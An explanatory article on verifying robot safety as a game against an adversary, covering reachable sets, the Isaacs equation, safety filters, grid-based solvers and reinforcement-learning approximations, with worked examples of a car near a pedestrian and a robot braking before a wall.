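# Safety verification as a game between a learning robot and an adversary

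## What is being verified, and why is it treated as a game?

Safety verification in robotics means showing that a robot will stay out of certain states, such as a collision or a fall, for as long as it runs. Simulation is the most direct check, but *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) points out that it follows only one trajectory at a time. A robot that works among people faces far more trajectories than anyone could simulate. In the game-theoretic approach, the engineer instead treats everything the robot does not control (a gust of wind, an error in the robot's model of its own motion, a person stepping off the kerb) as the moves of one imaginary player, the adversary, that tries to make the robot fail. A policy that keeps the robot safe against the best possible adversary also keeps it safe against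 any weaker one within the same limits.

Engineers who treat a pedestrian as an adversary assume only that they can't predict which of the possible actions the pedestrian will take, not that the pedestrian wants to be hit.

### A car and a person crossing

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car approaching someone who is crossing the road. The car cannot yet tell whether the person is walking or riding a Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled scooter. In the model, both pedestrians and Segway riders can drift at up to 0.75 m/s along one axis. A pedestrian can also move at up to 2 m/s in either direction along the other axis, while a Segway rider can move along it at up to 8 m/s, but in only one direction. The car has to reach a point 85 m along the road without hitting the person or leaving the roadway.

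The *state*, written x, is the list of numbers that describes the physical situation at one moment. In this example it has seven numbers, five for the car and two for the person's position. The robot chooses the *control*, such as acceleration and steering. The *adversary action* is the input the robot does not choose, mainly the person's velocity. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *failure set* contains the states the robot must never enter, and engineers usually describe it with a *safety margin* g(x), a function that is negative exactly in those states. For the car, g could be the smaller of the gap to the person and the gap to the road's edge, where a gap counts as negative once the car overlaps the person or a wheel crosses the edge.

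Keeping g positive at this moment is not enough. A fast car can be several metres from a wall and already past the point where braking or steering would save it; Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, uses this example to introduce what roboticists call inevitable collision states. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats the same difficulty as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which every continuation ends badly. So the object to verify is smaller than "everywhere outside the failure set". It is the *safe set*, which Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023), in *ISAACS*, define with three quantifiers. A state is safe if there is one robot policy such that, for every adversary policy and at every later time, the system is outside the failure set. With πᵘ for the robot's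 policy, πᵈ for the adversary's and F for the failure set, the condition reads:

∃ πᵘ ∀ πᵈ ∀ t: x(t) ∉ F

The order of the first two quantifiers matters. Suppose the car is too close to stop and must swerve left or right within a single control step, while the person moves left or right in that same step. They collide if both go to the same side. Under the proper order, a single robot policy must work against every adversary policy, so the state is unsafe because neither swerve avoids both of the person's possible moves. If the quantifiers were swapped, each adversary policy would only need some robot policy that works against it. The state would then pass, since the car can swerve right if the person's rule is to go left, and left if the rule is to go right. But the car could only do this if it knew the person's rule before choosing its own.

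A single policy can include different manoeuvres for different actions by the person. For example, a car farther back can brake if the person speeds up and drive on if the person stops.

Mitchell and colleagues let the adversary respond to the control the robot is applying at that instant, but not to its future controls. They chose this as the cautious assumption, because the extra knowledge can only enlarge the region they label unsafe. Often it makes no difference. Bernhard (2015) explains in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* that when each player's control moves only that player's own body, the order in which the players commit doesn't matter in continuous time. The problem in the swerving example arose because neither side could react during a control step. Mathematicians have also proved that, for essentially all pursuit games of interest, every starting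 state is either safe for the evader or lost.

### Why random tests do not settle the matter

In random testing, an engineer draws many scenarios from some distribution and counts failures to estimate how often the robot fails under that distribution. This estimate is useful, but it is a different quantity from the one above. Suppose a crash requires ten unlucky moves in a row by the person, and the simulator picks the unlucky move half the time. Then one run in 1,024 ends in a crash, and the robot passes about 99.9 per cent of runs. A competent adversary produces the crash on the first run. If the crash takes twenty such moves, random testing produces it about once in a million runs, while the adversary still needs only one run.

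Hu (2025), in *From Gambits to Assurances*, asks whether it is sufficient for an autonomous vehicle to avoid a fallen cyclist 99.9 per cent of the time. Hu argues that statistics need to be complemented by a worst-case assurance that holds under a vetted set of operating conditions. The difference between statistical and worst-case approaches matters in training as well as testing. Hsu and colleagues trained controllers for a small simulated race car, some against randomly drawn disturbances and some against a learned adversary. As they raised the limit on the disturbances, the controllers with random training quickly became less safe, while the one trained against the strongest adversary lost the least safety.

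Worst-case assurance also has a weakness, because it holds only within the limits the engineer sets. If the engineer allows a pedestrian 2 m/s and someone sprints, the guarantee no longer applies, and the calculation doesn't give the odds of that happening. Wider limits cover the sprinter but leave fewer states that count as safe for the car. Hu also notes that a vehicle might reach its 99.9 per cent only by always stopping and waiting for the person to move away. Most of the research on learning in these games is an attempt to get the assurance without so much caution.

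### Forward and backward reachability

*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to turn limits on behaviour into a region to avoid. They differ in whether they account for the robot's ability to react.

*Forward reachability* predicts everywhere the other agent could be after a given time, and the robot then plans a path that avoids the whole region. In the crossing scene, a pedestrian could move up to 6 m in either direction within three seconds, and a Segway rider could move up to 24 m in one direction. If the car cannot tell which it faces, it has to treat an area 30 m long and 4.5 m wide as blocked. It plans as if it will get no new information about the person's position during those three seconds. Leung and colleagues conclude that the method is practical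 only over short horizons with frequent recomputation, because otherwise the blocked region may leave no path.

*Backward reachability* starts from the failure set and works back in time to find the states from which no controller can prevent failure against the worst adversary. The calculation lets the robot respond at every step, so a state counts as unsafe only when no response can prevent failure. If the person swerves towards the car, for example, the car can swerve too. Over a long horizon, the states outside the backward reachable set form the safe set defined earlier. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the shape of these regions with two aircraft that must keep five miles apart. The unsafe region extends many miles ahead of an aircraft but hardly at all behind it, because aircraft only fly forwards.

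Of the two methods, backward reachability takes more computation, so Leung and colleagues do that work offline and store the result in a table, which the car can consult almost instantly. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021) reports that the method often flags safe states as unsafe, because it assumes the modelled human is hostile and free to take any action. Below, *worst-case reachability* means this classical calculation, done over the physical state alone and against a fixed set of adversary actions. In the crossing scene, it still treats the 8 m/s Segway as possible no matter how long the person has been strolling.

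### What a safety filter does

The car must reach its destination as well as stay safe, so in practice engineers split the work. A *task policy* pursues the goal, a *fallback policy* only preserves safety, and a *safety filter* monitors the task policy and overrides it when necessary. In the simplest version, described by Hsu and colleagues, the filter looks up a number V for the current state. V is zero or higher if the state is in the safe set and negative otherwise. While V stays above a small threshold, the task policy drives. When V falls below the threshold, the fallback policy takes over. The state is still safe at that point, so there is a control that keeps it safe. The threshold is slightly above zero to allow for numerical errors and delays.

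An advantage of this arrangement is that it works with any task policy. One filter can supervise a planner, a neural network or a human operator, as Derajić notes, but its guarantee holds only if the motion model, the assumed uncertainty and the safe set are correct.

Leung and colleagues object that abrupt switching discards the planner's aims completely whenever the fallback steps in. Near the boundary, several controls are often still safe, not just the most evasive one, so their controller passes the whole set of safe controls to the car's tracking system as a constraint and lets it choose the one closest to the plan. The controller ran at 100 Hz on a full-scale car that had to swap lanes with another vehicle, and it avoided collisions when the other vehicle behaved dangerously. Hu argues that a task policy that ignores possible close calls will keep triggering the filter and needlessly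 hurt the robot's performance.

### What the robot learns, and how an adversary could use it

The robot described so far does not learn. In practice, robots learn at least two things that affect safety, a model of physics and a belief about other agents, and the adversary can exploit each.

A physics model learned from recorded motion predicts the next state from the current state and control. It will be wrong somewhere, typically in conditions that the recordings did not cover, and a wrong prediction can make an unsafe motion look feasible. To guard against this, the engineer lets the adversary choose the error. Hsu and colleagues add an error term to each of the race car's five equations of motion and let the adversary set all five at every step, up to a fixed bound. Even small errors can add up. With the bound of 0.1 that they used to test their filters, the adversary can push the car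 sideways at 0.1 m/s. The car is 0.2 m wide and its road is 1.2 m wide, so five seconds of uncorrected drift take it from the centre to the edge. Mitchell and colleagues caution that such an adversary can be too strong, because it may keep changing a quantity that is constant in reality, such as a vehicle's mass.

Engineers often set the size of the bound with *conformal prediction*, a method that turns errors on held-out samples into a limit that holds with a chosen probability. For example, an engineer runs the model on 99 samples that were not used in training, ranks the errors and takes the 95th smallest. The error on a new sample will then be no larger than this with probability at least 95 per cent. This guarantee requires the new sample to come from the same source as the old ones, an assumption that may fail if an adversary influences where the robot goes.

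The belief concerns the other agent's *type*, the hidden trait that determines what it can do. In this example, the type is either pedestrian or Segway rider. *Bayesian updating* multiplies the probability of each type by how likely that type was to produce the observed action, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the car starts at even odds and observes a movement that is twice as likely from a pedestrian as from a Segway rider, the probability of a pedestrian rises to two thirds. After three such movements, it reaches eight ninths.

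An opponent can exploit this without doing anything impossible. In one test case, Hu and colleagues score each observed velocity by its distance from the type's average, which is 0 m/s for a pedestrian and 4 m/s for a rider under the limits given above. A rider travelling at 2 m/s therefore does not change the car's belief, and a slower one makes the car more confident that the rider is a pedestrian. If the car then stops guarding against Segway speeds, the rider can accelerate into its path. Hu and colleagues address this by including the car's belief in the game's state.

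Learning is also used to compute the policies when the state has too many numbers for an exact solution. In *reinforcement learning*, a program improves a policy by trial and error in simulation. Many versions train two neural networks together, an *actor* that picks the actions and a *critic* that estimates how well things will turn out after an action. The critic's estimates determine which way to change the actor. Hsu and colleagues use one critic and two actors, one for the robot and one for its adversary.

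### From pursuit games to reachable sets

The game is much older than learning robots. Rufus Isaacs was a mathematician at the RAND Corporation from 1948 to 1954, where his colleagues were debating how a missile should chase an aircraft. MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs* quotes him recalling that every scheme they proposed failed against some evasive move, until it became clear that they could not answer the question without also asking how the aircraft should best evade. In his first report on the subject, *Games of Pursuit* (1951), a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot; a robot car plays that game with the aims reversed. A mathematical journal rejected the work, and according to Breitner, in *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, the theory appeared only in internal RAND papers until Isaacs's book came out in 1965. The Isaacs equation,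 which defines the value of the game, also presupposed a smooth solution, and *HJ-Gauss* (2026) notes that the value is seldom regular enough for that. Bernhard credits Crandall and Lions with solving this problem by devising a weaker notion called a viscosity solution, and Evans and Souganidis with applying it to games in the 1980s. In 2005, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin proved that a viscosity solution of one such equation describes the backward reachable set exactly, for nonlinear motion and two opposed players, and they released software that approximates it on a grid.

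## How does the value of the game tell safe states from unsafe ones?

A state is safe if a robot policy can keep the system out of the failure set whatever the adversary does. Because each state is either safe or unsafe, this is what game theorists call a *game of kind*, a contest with only two outcomes. A contest with a numerical score is a *game of degree*. Scored games are much easier to compute, so engineers convert the safety question into one. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual conversion, called the level-set method. The engineer picks a score whose sign encodes whether a state is safe, solves the scored game, and checks the sign for each state.

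The safety margin g supplies the score. A suitable g always exists, because the engineer can take the distance to the failure set and count it as negative inside. Along a trajectory x(0), x(1), x(2) and so on, the payoff J is the smallest margin the robot ever has:

J = min over t of g(x(t))

The robot tries to make J large and the adversary tries to make it small. J is negative exactly when the robot enters the failure set at some moment, even if it leaves again afterwards. A sum over time, the usual score in reinforcement learning, would not work here, since a long stretch of comfortable clearance could cancel out a crash. The *value* V(x) is the payoff from state x when both sides play as well as they can and the robot commits to its policy first:

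V(x) = max over πᵘ, min over πᵈ, of J

### A robot braking before a wall

Derajić solves by hand the simple case of a robot driving straight at a wall. Let p be the gap to the wall in metres and s the speed towards it. The margin is the gap, g = p. A robot that brakes at b m/s² needs s²/(2b) metres to stop, so at 6 m/s with 4 m/s² of braking it needs 36/8 = 4.5 m. The gap is smallest once the robot has stopped, so V = p − s²/(2b) while it approaches the wall, and V = p if it is standing still or backing away.

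Now add an adversary. Suppose the floor may slope towards the wall, and the worst slope takes away 1 m/s² of braking. That leaves 3 m/s², and the robot needs 6 m. If measurements show that the slope never costs more than 0.5 m/s², the robot needs 36/7, or about 5.1 m. Here is what this means for a robot 5.5 m from the wall:

| Braking the adversary can remove | Stopping distance from 6 m/s | V at 5.5 m and 6 m/s | Highest safe speed at 5.5 m |
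|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.5 m | 1.0 m | 6.6 m/s |
| 0.5 m/s² | 5.1 m | 0.36 m | 6.2 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 6.0 m | −0.5 m | 5.7 m/s |

The robot is in the same physical state in every row, with the same 5.5 m margin, but it is safe in the first two rows and unsafe in the last. The size of V shows how safe or unsafe it is. A value of 1.0 means the robot can stop a metre short of the wall even in the worst case, and −0.5 means it needs half a metre more than it has.

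The safe set contains every approaching state with p at least s²/(2b), and every state outside the wall where the robot is still or moving away. Doubling the speed quadruples the gap the robot needs. V cannot exceed g, because the minimum includes the present moment. Derajić interprets the difference g − V as the clearance that the robot's dynamics use up. In this example, that difference is exactly the stopping distance.

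### Deriving the Isaacs equation

The definition of V ranges over all policies and endless futures, which nobody can search directly. The Isaacs equation replaces the search with a comparison across one time step. Let f(x, u, d) be the next state when the robot applies control u and the adversary applies d. The smallest margin over the whole future is either the margin now or the smallest margin from the next state onwards, whichever is less:

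J(x(0), x(1), …) = min{ g(x(0)), J(x(1), x(2), …) }

Neither player can change g(x(0)) any more. They can only influence the next state, and if both go on playing optimally, the rest of the game is worth V at that state. Therefore:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u, min over d, of V(f(x, u, d)) }

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. V(f(x, u, d)) is the value of the game one step later. The minimum over d selects the adversary action that is worst for the robot, given the robot's control u. The maximum over u then selects the control with the best worst case. The outer minimum includes the present margin, so good behaviour later cannot make up for a failure now. If there is no adversary, the minimum over d drops out. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) builds a filter for a walking robot on this one-player version, except that it counts a margin of exactly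 zero as failure.

The equation can have more than one solution, and V is the largest. For example, if g never falls below −10, the constant function −20 is also a solution, since the smaller of g(x) and −20 is always −20. To find V, a program starts with V = g everywhere and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. After k rounds, it has computed the margin the robot can guarantee throughout the next k steps. This margin never rises as k grows, because a longer future gives the adversary more chances to reduce it.

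When the robot is 5.5 m from the wall and moving towards it at 6 m/s on the worst slope, it covers 4.5 m in the first second of full braking, so its guaranteed margin over a one-second horizon is +1.0 m. After two seconds it would have covered 6 m and stopped, so the guaranteed margin is −0.5 m for a two-second horizon and any longer one. A check over only one second would pass this state, even though the robot cannot avoid hitting the wall.

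### Why zero marks the largest set the robot can defend

Suppose V(x) is zero or more. According to the equation, V(x) is no larger than the max-min term, so the robot has a control that keeps V from falling at the next step, whatever the adversary does. The same holds at every later state, so V stays at or above zero. The margin g is never less than V, so it never becomes negative.

If V(x) is instead negative, even the best robot policy has a negative worst case, so the adversary can make any robot policy fail. The states with V ≥ 0 are therefore exactly those from which the robot can avoid failure whatever the adversary does. A cautious designer may use a smaller set, but no controller can guarantee safety throughout a larger one under the same assumptions. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) states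 the result for continuous time, where this set is the *maximal robust controlled invariant set*. A robot inside the set can stay inside it ("invariant") against every allowed disturbance ("robust").

They also prove a stronger result, which uses the size of V as well as its sign. For any level α ≥ 0, the robot can stay within the set of states with V ≥ α, and the disturbance bound needs to be correct only at the states where V equals α. In the wall example, a robot that starts with V = 2 and brakes fully will stop at least 2 m from the wall. If the last 2 m of floor are icy, the assumed bound of 1 m/s² is far too small there, but the robot still stops safely because it never reaches the ice. Fisac and colleagues use this result to let the safety controller step in early when new measurements cast doubt on the model.

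### The fallback policy and the switching rule

The maximising control in the Isaacs equation is the fallback policy. For the robot approaching the wall, it is full braking. It need not be unique: with an obstacle dead ahead, swerving left and swerving right may be equally good, and the designer can pick either. With ε for its threshold, the switching filter described earlier follows this rule:

apply the task policy if V(x) ≥ ε, and the fallback policy otherwise

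If the filter could monitor V continuously, ε = 0 would be enough in theory. V changes gradually along a trajectory, so the robot can leave the safe set only by passing through V = 0, where the fallback policy prevents V from falling further. But real filters check at intervals, and V can fall a long way between checks. Suppose the robot is moving at 6 m/s, the task policy accelerates at 4 m/s² towards the wall, and the slope adds another 1 m/s². Over a tenth of a second, the speed rises to 6.5 m/s, the gap shrinks by about 0.63 m, and V falls by about 1.7 m. A filter that checks ten times per second therefore needs an ε of about 1.7 m at this speed. If it checks a hundred times per second, 0.16 m is enough.

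A filter can avoid most of this allowance by testing the proposed control instead of the current state. It computes the lowest V that the adversary could cause at the next step if the robot applied the task policy's control, and allows the control if that value is zero or more. This requires an extra calculation in every cycle.

When the filter steps in, it could also apply the safe control closest to the task policy's choice, as Leung and colleagues' controller does. Fisac and colleagues prefer the fallback control because it raises V the most, and the extra margin helps if the model is wrong. Smoother filters limit how fast V may fall, so they begin to act before the robot reaches the boundary.

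### The equation in continuous time

Physical robots move continuously, and most of the classical theory uses a continuous-time version of the equation. Let V(x, t) be the value of a game that starts at time t and ends at a fixed time T, and let f now give the rate of change of the state. Over a short interval Δt, the state moves by f·Δt and the Isaacs equation becomes:

V(x, t) = min{ g(x), max over u, min over d, of V(x + f·Δt, t + Δt) }

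For small Δt, the last term is about V(x, t) plus Δt times the rate at which V changes along the motion. Subtracting V(x, t) from both sides and letting Δt shrink gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality:

min{ g(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over d, of ∇V·f(x, u, d) } = 0, with V(x, T) = g(x)

The gradient ∇V lists how quickly V changes with each state variable, and its product with f is how quickly V changes as the robot moves. Neither expression in the braces can be negative, and at least one must be zero. If g − V is zero, g is now at its lowest value in the whole game, as it is for a robot backing away from the wall. If the other expression is zero, g has yet to reach its lowest value, and V stays constant as long as both sides play optimally. When the horizon is long enough for V to settle, the term ∂V/∂t disappears.

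The wall example satisfies this equation. If the slope can reduce braking by at most 1 m/s², V = p − s²/6. When the robot brakes at u and the slope reduces that braking by d, V changes at a rate of −s + (s/3)(u − d). The robot's best choice is u = 4 and the adversary's is d = 1, which makes this rate zero. On a level floor d is zero, so full braking at 6 m/s raises V at 2 m/s. The robot therefore regains margin when the adversary is weak, and the filter can soon return control to the task policy.

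### Who sees whose move

In the Isaacs equation, the robot chooses u first and the adversary responds. The definition with policies gives the adversary the same advantage, even though each policy depends only on the state, because the adversary chooses its policy after the robot's and can work out what the robot will do in every state.

If the adversary commits first and the robot responds, the value is never lower than in the original order. In the earlier swerving example, where the margin is −1 for a collision and +1 otherwise, the value rises from −1 to +1.

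*Isaacs's condition* states when the order makes no difference in continuous time:

max over u, min over d, of ∇V·f = min over d, max over u, of ∇V·f

The order in which the players choose does not matter when the robot's action and the adversary's action enter the motion as separate terms that add together, as braking and slope do. Each player then optimises its own term and cannot affect the other's. Fisac and colleagues assume this separation in their 2017 framework, so they could let either player choose second without changing the solution. The order can matter when the actions multiply. For example, suppose a robot's steering may be wired backwards, so that its sideways speed is u·d, where the robot chooses u and the adversary chooses d, each either +1 or −1, and whoever chooses second decides which way the robot goes.

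Isaacs's condition concerns the slope of V at one point, so it does not cover the swerving example, where a single long control step can carry the car from one side of the person to the other. As the steps get shorter, the two values converge.

Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints*, define two values, one where the robot has the advantage and one where the adversary does, and say that the game "has value" when the two are equal. If they differ, safety analysis uses the more cautious value, which gives the adversary the advantage.

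Mitchell and colleagues let the adversary see the robot's present control but not its future ones. This rule needs a careful definition in continuous time, because there is no gap between one move and the next. Mathematicians define it using *non-anticipative strategies*. A strategy of this kind maps the robot's whole control signal to a disturbance signal for the adversary, and if two control signals are the same up to some time, the adversary's responses to them must also be the same up to that time.

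Papers usually write the resulting value as a minimum over the adversary's strategies followed by a maximum over the robot's controls. In a sense the adversary chooses first, but it chooses a rule for replying to the robot's controls, so it still has the advantage. Bansal and colleagues add that the disturbance doesn't have to observe the controls. Among all possible gusts, one will be the worst for the control the robot chose, and the analysis has to cover that gust.

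### When the robot must also reach a goal

A robot can usually stay safe by standing still, so engineers often ask for more. In a *reach-avoid game* the robot must enter a target set without entering the failure set first. Let ℓ(x) be a second function that is zero or positive exactly in the target. The robot's payoff is the best it can get at any moment τ, where the score at τ is the smaller of ℓ at that moment and the lowest margin so far:

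max over τ of min{ ℓ(x(τ)), min over t ≤ τ of g(x(t)) }

The same one-step argument as before leads to:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), max over u, min over d, of V(f(x, u, d)) } }

The new maximum gives the robot a choice between taking its score now and playing on. As before, V ≥ 0 means that the robot can succeed. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, derive the one-player version with the signs reversed. For two players in continuous time, the variational inequality gains a second limit on V:

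min{ g − V, max{ ℓ − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over d, of ∇V·f } } = 0

Solving the two problems separately and keeping the states that are both safe and able to reach the target gives the wrong set. Some states allow either outcome but not both. For example, a car may be able to reach its destination only by cutting in front of a pedestrian, and to stay safe only by stopping. Other states are outside the safe set but still count as a success, because the robot reaches the target before it fails. On the worst slope, the robot at 5.5 m and 6 m/s cannot avoid the wall, but it passes a mark 3 m ahead before hitting it. If the robot only has to pass that mark, the reach-avoid value is positive.

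This behaviour can be useful when the target is a precondition for something else. For example, Hsu and Rubies-Royo's paper mentions a car that must not enter a junction until conflicting traffic can see it. But an engineer who wants lasting safety has to either choose a target in which the robot can remain safe, such as standing still at the mark, or use the alternative payoff from the 2014 paper by Fisac and colleagues, which enforces the constraints for the whole game.

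### What the guarantee assumes

If V is exact, a robot that starts in a state where V ≥ 0 and obeys a correctly timed filter never enters the failure set. This guarantee is deterministic, but it requires that the motion model and the adversary bound be correct and that the robot know its own state.

Experiments by Fisac and colleagues in 2017 show that a robust safety policy can fail when its bound is wrong. A small quadrotor learned to fly up and down near the ground while a safety controller supervised it. When the experimenters turned on a fan, the airflow was unlike anything in the model, and the quadrotor could hit the ground even while following the safety policy. A version that compared incoming measurements with the bound detected the mismatch and kept away from the uncertain region.

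Using V to judge safety assumes that the robot knows its true state, but a real robot has only an estimate from noisy sensors. If the true gap is 5.8 m and the sensor reads 6.2 m, a robot doing 6 m/s on the worst slope computes V = +0.2 instead of −0.2. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, give two reasons why a filter that treats the estimate as the truth is unsound. The true state may already be unsafe when the filter intervenes, and the estimation error keeps changing, so an allowance that covers it now may not cover it later. A large fixed allowance makes the robot needlessly cautious wherever its sensors are accurate.

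Paudel and Borquez instead add the estimate and its uncertainty to the state of the game, and let the adversary choose how surprising each new measurement is, within limits set by the current uncertainty. In their simulations, this nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred with the ordinary filter, and the robots were less cautious than with equally safe fixed allowances. The guarantee is weaker than the classical one, because it only keeps the true state outside the failure set with at least a chosen probability, say 99 per cent, at each instant. Fewer than 99 per cent of whole runs may be free of failures, since different runs can fail at different instants.

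### Solving the game on a grid, and what it costs

For the wall, one line of algebra gives V. For most robots there is no formula, and the standard method is *dynamic programming* on a grid. The program divides the range of each state variable into evenly spaced points and stores one value of V for every combination of points. In the procedure Derajić describes, the program first sets V equal to g at every grid point, then steps backwards in time. At each step, it estimates the gradient of V at every grid point from the neighbouring points, finds the best control and the worst disturbance, and updates V. If the new V is larger than g, the program replaces it with g. It repeats these steps until the values almost stop changing. The robot can then look up V and its gradient by interpolating between grid points.

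The trouble is that, with 51 points per variable, each additional variable multiplies the size of the table by 51. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) reports one of the fastest solvers so far, which runs on a graphics processor and takes 0.22 seconds for four variables at this resolution. The other times below are extrapolations that assume time grows in proportion to the number of grid points.

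| State variables | Grid points | Memory at 4 bytes per point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.8 million | 27 MB | 0.22 s |
| 5 | 345 million | 1.4 GB | 11 s |
| 6 | 17.6 billion | 70 GB | 10 minutes |
| 7 | 897 billion | 3.6 TB | 8 hours |

The table for six variables doesn't fit in the 20 GB of memory on the desktop graphics card used in those tests, and the crossing scene described earlier has seven variables. A coarser grid helps. With 31 points per variable, the four-variable problem takes 16 milliseconds, fast enough to repeat 30 times per second on the robot. But a coarse grid blurs the most important part of the safe set, its boundary.

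Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables. Hsu and colleagues, in *ISAACS*, put it at six at most, citing Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022), in *OptimizedDP*, whose software ran about ten times as fast as other toolboxes. Hsu and colleagues could still compute a grid solution for the five-variable race car, which contained about 91 million numbers and took up 0.7 GB, and they used it as the reference for judging their learned policies. Faster hardware and software raise the limit only slowly, since handling one more variable at this resolution takes a machine 51 times as powerful.

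Even a finished table is only an approximation. The error shrinks as the grid gets finer, but it can be large at practical resolutions. In the four-variable pursuit problems used to test the 2026 graphics-processor solver, different software libraries at the same resolution gave values of V that differed by about 0.35, while V varied over a range of about 2.6. The solver's paper recommends treating a thin band around the computed boundary as uncertain.

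Bansal and colleagues describe methods for larger systems whose structure allows engineers to divide them into subsystems. The methods solve each subsystem on its own grid and combine the results, and they have produced reachable sets for a quadrotor model with ten variables. When a variable keeps the subsystems from separating cleanly, the engineer can let the adversary control it, as if the variable could take any value in its range at any time. This removes a dimension from the grid but makes the result more cautious, so the safe set is smaller.

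Each table is also valid for only one failure set. When a robot sees a new obstacle, g changes and the old V no longer applies. For a robot that has many joints or meets new surroundings every few seconds, engineers therefore replace the table with a neural network that approximates V.

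## How is the game solved when the state is too large for a grid?

The neural network that replaces the table estimates V from the state, and it does not have to grow fiftyfold with each new variable. No program can visit every state of a large system, so the training program simulates runs and adjusts the network at the states that come up. Each adjustment brings the network's output closer to the right-hand side of an equation like the Isaacs equation. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues found a version of the equation that suits this kind of learning in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019). According to *ISAACS*, they used it on systems with up to 18 state variables, three times as many as a grid can handle.

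### A discount that lets learning converge

The Isaacs equation can have several solutions, and the grid method finds the right one because it starts from V = g. A neural network starts with arbitrary outputs, and each update uses the network's current estimate for the next state. It could therefore converge to a wrong solution, such as the constant −20 in the earlier example, and stay there however long training continues.

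The 2019 equation adds a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With an adversary included, as in *ISAACS*, it reads:

V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over u, min over d, of V(f(x, u, d)) }

One can think of γ as the chance that the run continues for another step. With probability 1 − γ it ends now, in which case only the present margin counts. The constant −20 is no longer a solution. Where the margin is 5 and γ is 0.9, the first update raises −20 to −17.5, and later updates raise it further.

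This always works because each update brings any two guesses for V closer together. If the guesses differ by at most c in any state, choosing the best and worst actions and comparing with g cannot widen that gap, and multiplying by γ shrinks it to at most γc. Such an update is called a *contraction*. It has only one solution, because an update leaves a solution unchanged but would bring two different solutions closer together. At γ = 0.99, a hundred rounds reduce any initial error to at most 37 per cent of its size. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another equation with a tighter contraction, which can speed up learning.

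In their 2021 work on reach-avoid games, Hsu and colleagues prove that learning with such an equation converges with probability one if there are finitely many states and actions and the program keeps exploring all of them. They note that the proof does not apply to deep neural networks.

### How the discount moves the boundary

The discounted V is never lower than the true V and is often higher, because discounting mixes in some of the present margin g, which V never exceeds. Some unsafe states therefore get a positive value.

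Discounting can make an unsafe state appear safe, as it does for the robot 5.5 m from the wall, moving at 6 m/s on the worst slope. In steps of one second, its margins under full braking are 5.5, 1.0 and −0.5 m, so the true V is −0.5. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35 one second before the end and 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × (−0.35) = +0.235 at the start. The equation therefore labels the state safe, although the robot will hit the wall. With γ = 0.99, the value at the start is −0.43, which has the right sign. But the discount applies at every step, so shorter steps make it stronger. At ten steps per second, γ = 0.99 gives only −0.09.

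Training programs therefore usually start with a low γ and raise it towards 1. The reach-avoid version errs in the other direction:

V(x) = (1 − γ) min{ ℓ(x), g(x) } + γ min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), max over u, min over d, of V(f(x, u, d)) } }

Here a run that ends before the robot reaches the target counts as a failure, because ℓ is negative outside the target. Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted reach-avoid set lies inside the true one and grows towards it as γ approaches 1. The proof applies to the exact solution of the equation, so a network's errors can still push the boundary outwards.

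Another option is to multiply the margin t steps ahead by γ to the power t. Chenevert, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems*, use this version to find the states from which a robot can stay in its target against any allowed disturbance:

V(x) = min{ g(x), γ max over u, min over d, of V(f(x, u, d)) }

Multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so an unsafe state has a negative value for every γ. In the wall example with γ = 0.9, the value is 0.81 × (−0.5), or about −0.41. In a safe state the discounted margins shrink towards zero, so V is exactly zero. The boundary between safe and unsafe states is exact, but V no longer measures how much room the robot has, and a filter with any positive threshold would reject every state. An error of only −0.001 in the network's output for a safe state will make the filter treat that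 state as unsafe.

### Newer safety equations

*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the 2019 equation for inserting the discount ad hoc. In *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues instead derive a contraction from a discounted score for a whole trajectory. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) goes further and establishes an exact match between a discounted equation that learning programs can sample and one in continuous time. The simple discount is still in use. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) trains cars using a discounted contraction with a worst-case disturbance.

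Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, point out that training is stable only if γ is below 1, but V is accurate only as γ approaches 1. They also object to updates that look one step ahead. If a robot will fall 100 steps from now, information about the fall has to pass back through 100 states, one update at a time, and the network can distort it at each state.

The method looks ahead a random number of steps, n, and takes the lowest margin along the way. It includes the network's estimate for the last state only with probability δⁿ, where δ is a constant below 1. The update is a contraction for any such δ, so a longer lookahead makes V more accurate without reducing stability. With a finite lookahead, any bias in V is still upward, as it is with the discount.

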